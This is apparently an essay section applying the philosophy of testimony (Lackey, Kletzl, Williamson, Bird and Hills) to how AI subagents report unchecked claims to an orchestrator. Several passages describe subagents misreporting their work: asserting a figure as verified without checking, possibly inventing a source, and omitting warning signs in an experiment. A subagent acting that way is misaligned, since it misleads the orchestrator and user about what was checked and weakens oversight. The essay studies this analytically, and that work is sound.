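A subagent that discloses it did not verify a figure is being honest, but the disclosure doesn't show where the figure came from. An orchestrator that had assumed the subagent verified the figure loses that reason for believing it and gains no other. The disclosure can then be a defeater, so the orchestrator may fail to learn from a candid report what it would have learned from a flat assertion.

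In LUCKY GUESS, the subagent's unqualified assertion gives the orchestrator a true belief about the flood wall that isn't knowledge. The subagent can't honestly attribute the date to anyone, because it found no source. If its instructions require a source, it must either leave the date out or invent a source. If it adds "I did not check this", the orchestrator loses no knowledge, since it couldn't have known the date anyway, and it can now know that the date is still open. But the subagent could say the same about the hydrologist's figure. Saying "I found no source and guessed 1961" would distinguish the two cases.

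### Kletzl's hidden attributions

The choice of wording matters less if flat statements sometimes contain an unspoken attribution. Kletzl argued this about Stella, Lackey's creationist teacher, in a paper in the Austrian Ludwig Wittgenstein Society's *Epistemology* (2011).

Lackey distinguishes direct from indirect testimony by its content. If John tells you that Cody ate the last cookie and you pass this on as "John said it was Cody", you testify directly about John and only indirectly about Cody. Kletzl objects that a lecturer on Plato would then keep switching between the two kinds, and instead classifies testimony by how the speaker would justify it. John would say that he saw Cody with the cookie in his mouth, so his testimony is direct. Stella would cite books and biologists, so hers is indirect even when she doesn't mention them.

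For direct testimony, Kletzl requires the first speaker in the chain to know the claim by some means other than testimony. For indirect testimony, the speaker must know that her source asserted the claim. Stella knows what the biologists assert, and the biologists know that it is true, so her pupils' knowledge is not a counterexample.

The second condition covers only the pupils' knowledge of what biologists say, but they also seem to have learned about human origins. Carter and Nickel suggest in a note that the pupils could perhaps get from knowing what biologists say to knowing about human origins, but that standard accounts of transmission might not cover this step. If the pupils reasoned from evidence about what experts say, they didn't learn about evolution simply by taking someone's word.

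Carter and Nickel also give two direct answers. The first is that science pupils take their teacher to be describing the world. This is convincing, because a speaker can't leave a qualification unstated when she knows her hearers won't supply it. The audience at a lecture on Plato would supply it.

Their second answer is less successful. In Grant Scholars, Stella teaches that a particle exists because three physicists confirmed it, but none of them believes it does. Carter and Nickel argue that even if Stella means "according to the physicists, the particle exists", she doesn't know this, because "according to" someone means "on that person's view" and the physicists don't hold that view. But Kletzl's principle is about what the source asserted, and one of the physicists asserted that the particle exists by publishing the observation in *Nature*.

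Grant Scholars still counts against Kletzl, for a different reason. That physicist's testimony is direct, so Kletzl's first condition requires the physicist to know that the particle exists, and knowing this requires believing it. Kletzl's reply to another case, Persistent Believer, doesn't seem to apply here, because the physicist observed the particle and could justify the assertion very well. In Persistent Believer, Millicent reports a badger despite having been told that her eyes are unreliable. Kletzl argues that she can't justify her assertion and so isn't part of the testimonial chain, and that her friend Bradley learns about the badger as if from a badger detector.

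### When reporting sources is the job

Kletzl's reply fits some subagents better than it fits Stella. If the orchestrator asks "What is in the town's records about the flood wall?", the answer "It opened in 1961" plainly means that the records give that date. Like the audience at the Plato lecture, the orchestrator can supply the missing words from its own question.

An orchestrator that asks a subagent how high a flood was can't tell from the figure alone whether the subagent found it on a page, calculated it from gauge readings or guessed it. Kletzl's test would sort such reports by what the subagent would say if asked for its reasons, but the orchestrator usually has only the final message. A guess would count as direct testimony and a copied figure as indirect, even if both were reported in the same words.

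A similar proposal has met a similar objection. Lackey calls statements like Stella's "selfless assertions" because the speaker sets aside her own beliefs and says what the evidence supports. In *Are Selfless Assertions Hedged?* (2019), Gaszczyk reports that Milić analyses them as hedged assertions, and objects that Milić gives no clear criterion for telling hedged assertions from flat ones. Kletzl has a criterion, but it won't help a hearer who can't ask questions.

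Even when the orchestrator understands that an unattributed sentence only reports the content of a source, the user may not. She didn't see the instructions, so if the orchestrator copies "It opened in 1961" into its answer, she has no reason to read it as a statement about what is in the records.

### Asserting only what one knows

Under Timothy Williamson's knowledge rule, one must "assert p only if one knows that p". One point in its favour is that "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Other philosophers propose weaker rules. Lackey's requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts.

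Williamson's rule forbids stating the date outright in LUCKY GUESS, even though the date is correct. In NEW RESULT, it forbids a subagent that doesn't believe the count from saying that the river was above the mark on 212 days, but allows it to say "my program returned 212" if it knows that. Lackey's rule might also allow the subagent to state the count outright, since a sound program may give it good enough reason to believe the result.

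Selfless assertions are a problem for Williamson's rule, because Stella seems to do her job well while asserting something she doesn't know. John Turri argued from an experimental study that such speakers do believe and know what they say, which would mean they follow the rule. Gaszczyk (2019), in *A Critique of Turri's Experimental Research on Selfless Assertions*, replies that the study is incomplete and the conclusion premature.

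The rule governs when a speaker may assert something, not when a hearer can learn from her. As Benton points out in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, it also leaves open whether knowing something is always enough to permit asserting it. A speaker might need to know something on particular grounds before she may state it flatly.

### Matilda's diagnosis

Lackey's *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge (2011)* argues that experts sometimes do need particular grounds. In the paper's example, Matilda, an oncologist, orders an ultrasound and an MRI for Derek, who has severe abdominal pain. The results arrive on her day off, and Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and diagnoses pancreatic cancer. Before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only the diagnosis. Matilda tells Derek that he has pancreatic cancer, and she is right.

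Lackey thinks that Matilda knows the diagnosis but shouldn't have stated it flatly. Her knowledge is second-hand, because it comes entirely from what Nancy told her, and isolated, because she knows almost nothing else relevant to whether Derek has this cancer. As his oncologist, she should be able to explain the diagnosis at least in part. If he asks how large the tumour is or what the scans showed, she has no answer, and Lackey thinks he would be right to feel "epistemically cheated".

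An orchestrator that gives a user a subagent's conclusion is in much the same position. It got the conclusion from the subagent that examined the evidence, and it may not be able to explain how the subagent counted the days if the user asks.

Anderson (2020) argues in *Knowledge and Assertion* that Matilda doesn't know the diagnosis, because she can't say whether the cancer is terminal or whether Derek needs surgery. This standard is too demanding. If a careful oncologist told Derek the diagnosis, he couldn't answer those questions either, but he would surely know that he had cancer.

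Benton makes a better criticism by changing the case so that Nancy is a fellow oncologist who sits in on the appointment. Matilda has the same weak grounds as before, but her statement no longer seems improper, since Nancy can answer Derek's questions. Benton suggests that in some versions of the case the flat statement misleads Derek about whose opinion he is getting. He also finds a tension in Lackey's position. She approves of the distraught doctor, who tells a child's parents what the evidence shows without believing it, but she faults Matilda, who knows that what she says is true.

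Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's verdict altogether. They imagine Matilda trying to follow it by telling Derek that Nancy's analysis clearly indicates cancer, that Nancy is a first-rate oncologist, that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that if Nancy knows it, it is true. When Derek asks whether he has cancer, Matilda replies that she isn't in a position to tell him. It is hard to defend a rule that lets her state all the premises but not the conclusion that obviously follows from them.

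They also argue that science would be impossible under Lackey's restriction. In their example, the physicist Fabiola wants to establish a claim *q*. One team shows by experiment that *p* is true, and another proves that if *p* is true, so is *q*. Fabiola checks neither result, because that would take weeks and probably be less reliable than the teams' own checks, and announces that *q* is true.

Fabiola's position resembles the orchestrator's in JOINED PIECES, but her teams have earned her trust in ways that subagents may not have. She chose people she had reason to rely on, the first team verified its new techniques, and some groups in the second team checked other groups' proofs. Bird and Hills have a good argument for letting her assert a result without attributing it once it has been checked, but the argument doesn't extend to a subagent that skipped the checking. Fabiola also tells the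 press that an experiment supports the first result and a proof supports the second, while a bare sentence in a summary doesn't tell the user what supports it.

### True but misleading

A flat report of an unchecked claim can therefore be true and give the orchestrator knowledge while still misrepresenting what the subagent did. Suppose that in COPIED CLAIM the orchestrator had asked the subagent to verify the height, and the subagent replied "The flood crested at 4.2 metres" without checking. The orchestrator would learn the height, at least under the chain principle, but would also falsely believe that the subagent had verified it.

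The false belief matters as soon as another report arrives. Suppose a second subagent also reports 4.2 metres. Their agreement is good evidence if each consulted a different measurement, but the second report adds almost nothing about the river if both copied the same page. If both simply assert the figure, the orchestrator can't tell which happened and may become far more confident than it should be. If both name the page, the orchestrator can see that it has one source.

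What a flat assertion suggests depends on what the hearer can reasonably expect. Bird and Hills give the example of a parliamentary-style hearing at which a manager, invited to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, merely repeats a co-worker's explanation. The committee may feel cheated because it invited him to use his own expertise. A colleague called from the audience at the last minute could repeat the same explanation without cheating anyone. Likewise, a subagent asked only to list what websites say misleads nobody by copying an unchecked figure.

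Bird and Hills add that the committee may learn the cause of the disaster from the manager without being in a position to know that it has learned it. The committee knows his technical record, but not whether he is good at choosing whom to believe. An orchestrator that receives a report that simply asserts a height may be in the same position. It knows the height, but if the user asks whether that is certain, it can't give a well-founded answer.

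### The cost of qualifying everything

Qualifications take up space that a short summary could give to findings. Suppose, for example, that a summary of 1,500 tokens holds 60 claims of 25 tokens each. If each claim needed another 15 tokens to give its source and what the subagent had checked, only 37 would fit. A provenance record also takes up space, though it kept most claims intact through five relays in Cao and Dou's experiment.

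A qualification attached to everything also stops being informative. If every sentence ends with "I did not check this", the orchestrator can't tell the hydrologist's figure from the guess. The subagent also has to state some things without qualification. "The page gives 4.2 metres" is a flat statement about the page, and if the subagent had to qualify that as well, it could never finish a report. The user asked how high the flood was, and an answer that only lists the figures from various pages leaves her to decide which to believe.

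Bird and Hills describe a laboratory with a better arrangement. The staff send the haematologist only the result when a blood test is straightforward, but if the data are at all problematic, they send the data too, so that she can interpret them herself. When she receives only a result, she can therefore infer that the staff saw no problem with the data.

Subagents could follow a similar convention, stating as fact what they had checked, naming the source of what they had only read, and labelling guesses. This depends on them noticing and reporting anything doubtful. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, nearly half of the weaker subagents' reports on the more damaging kind of false record left out the warning signs, so an orchestrator that took the missing warnings to mean the records were sound would have been wrong.
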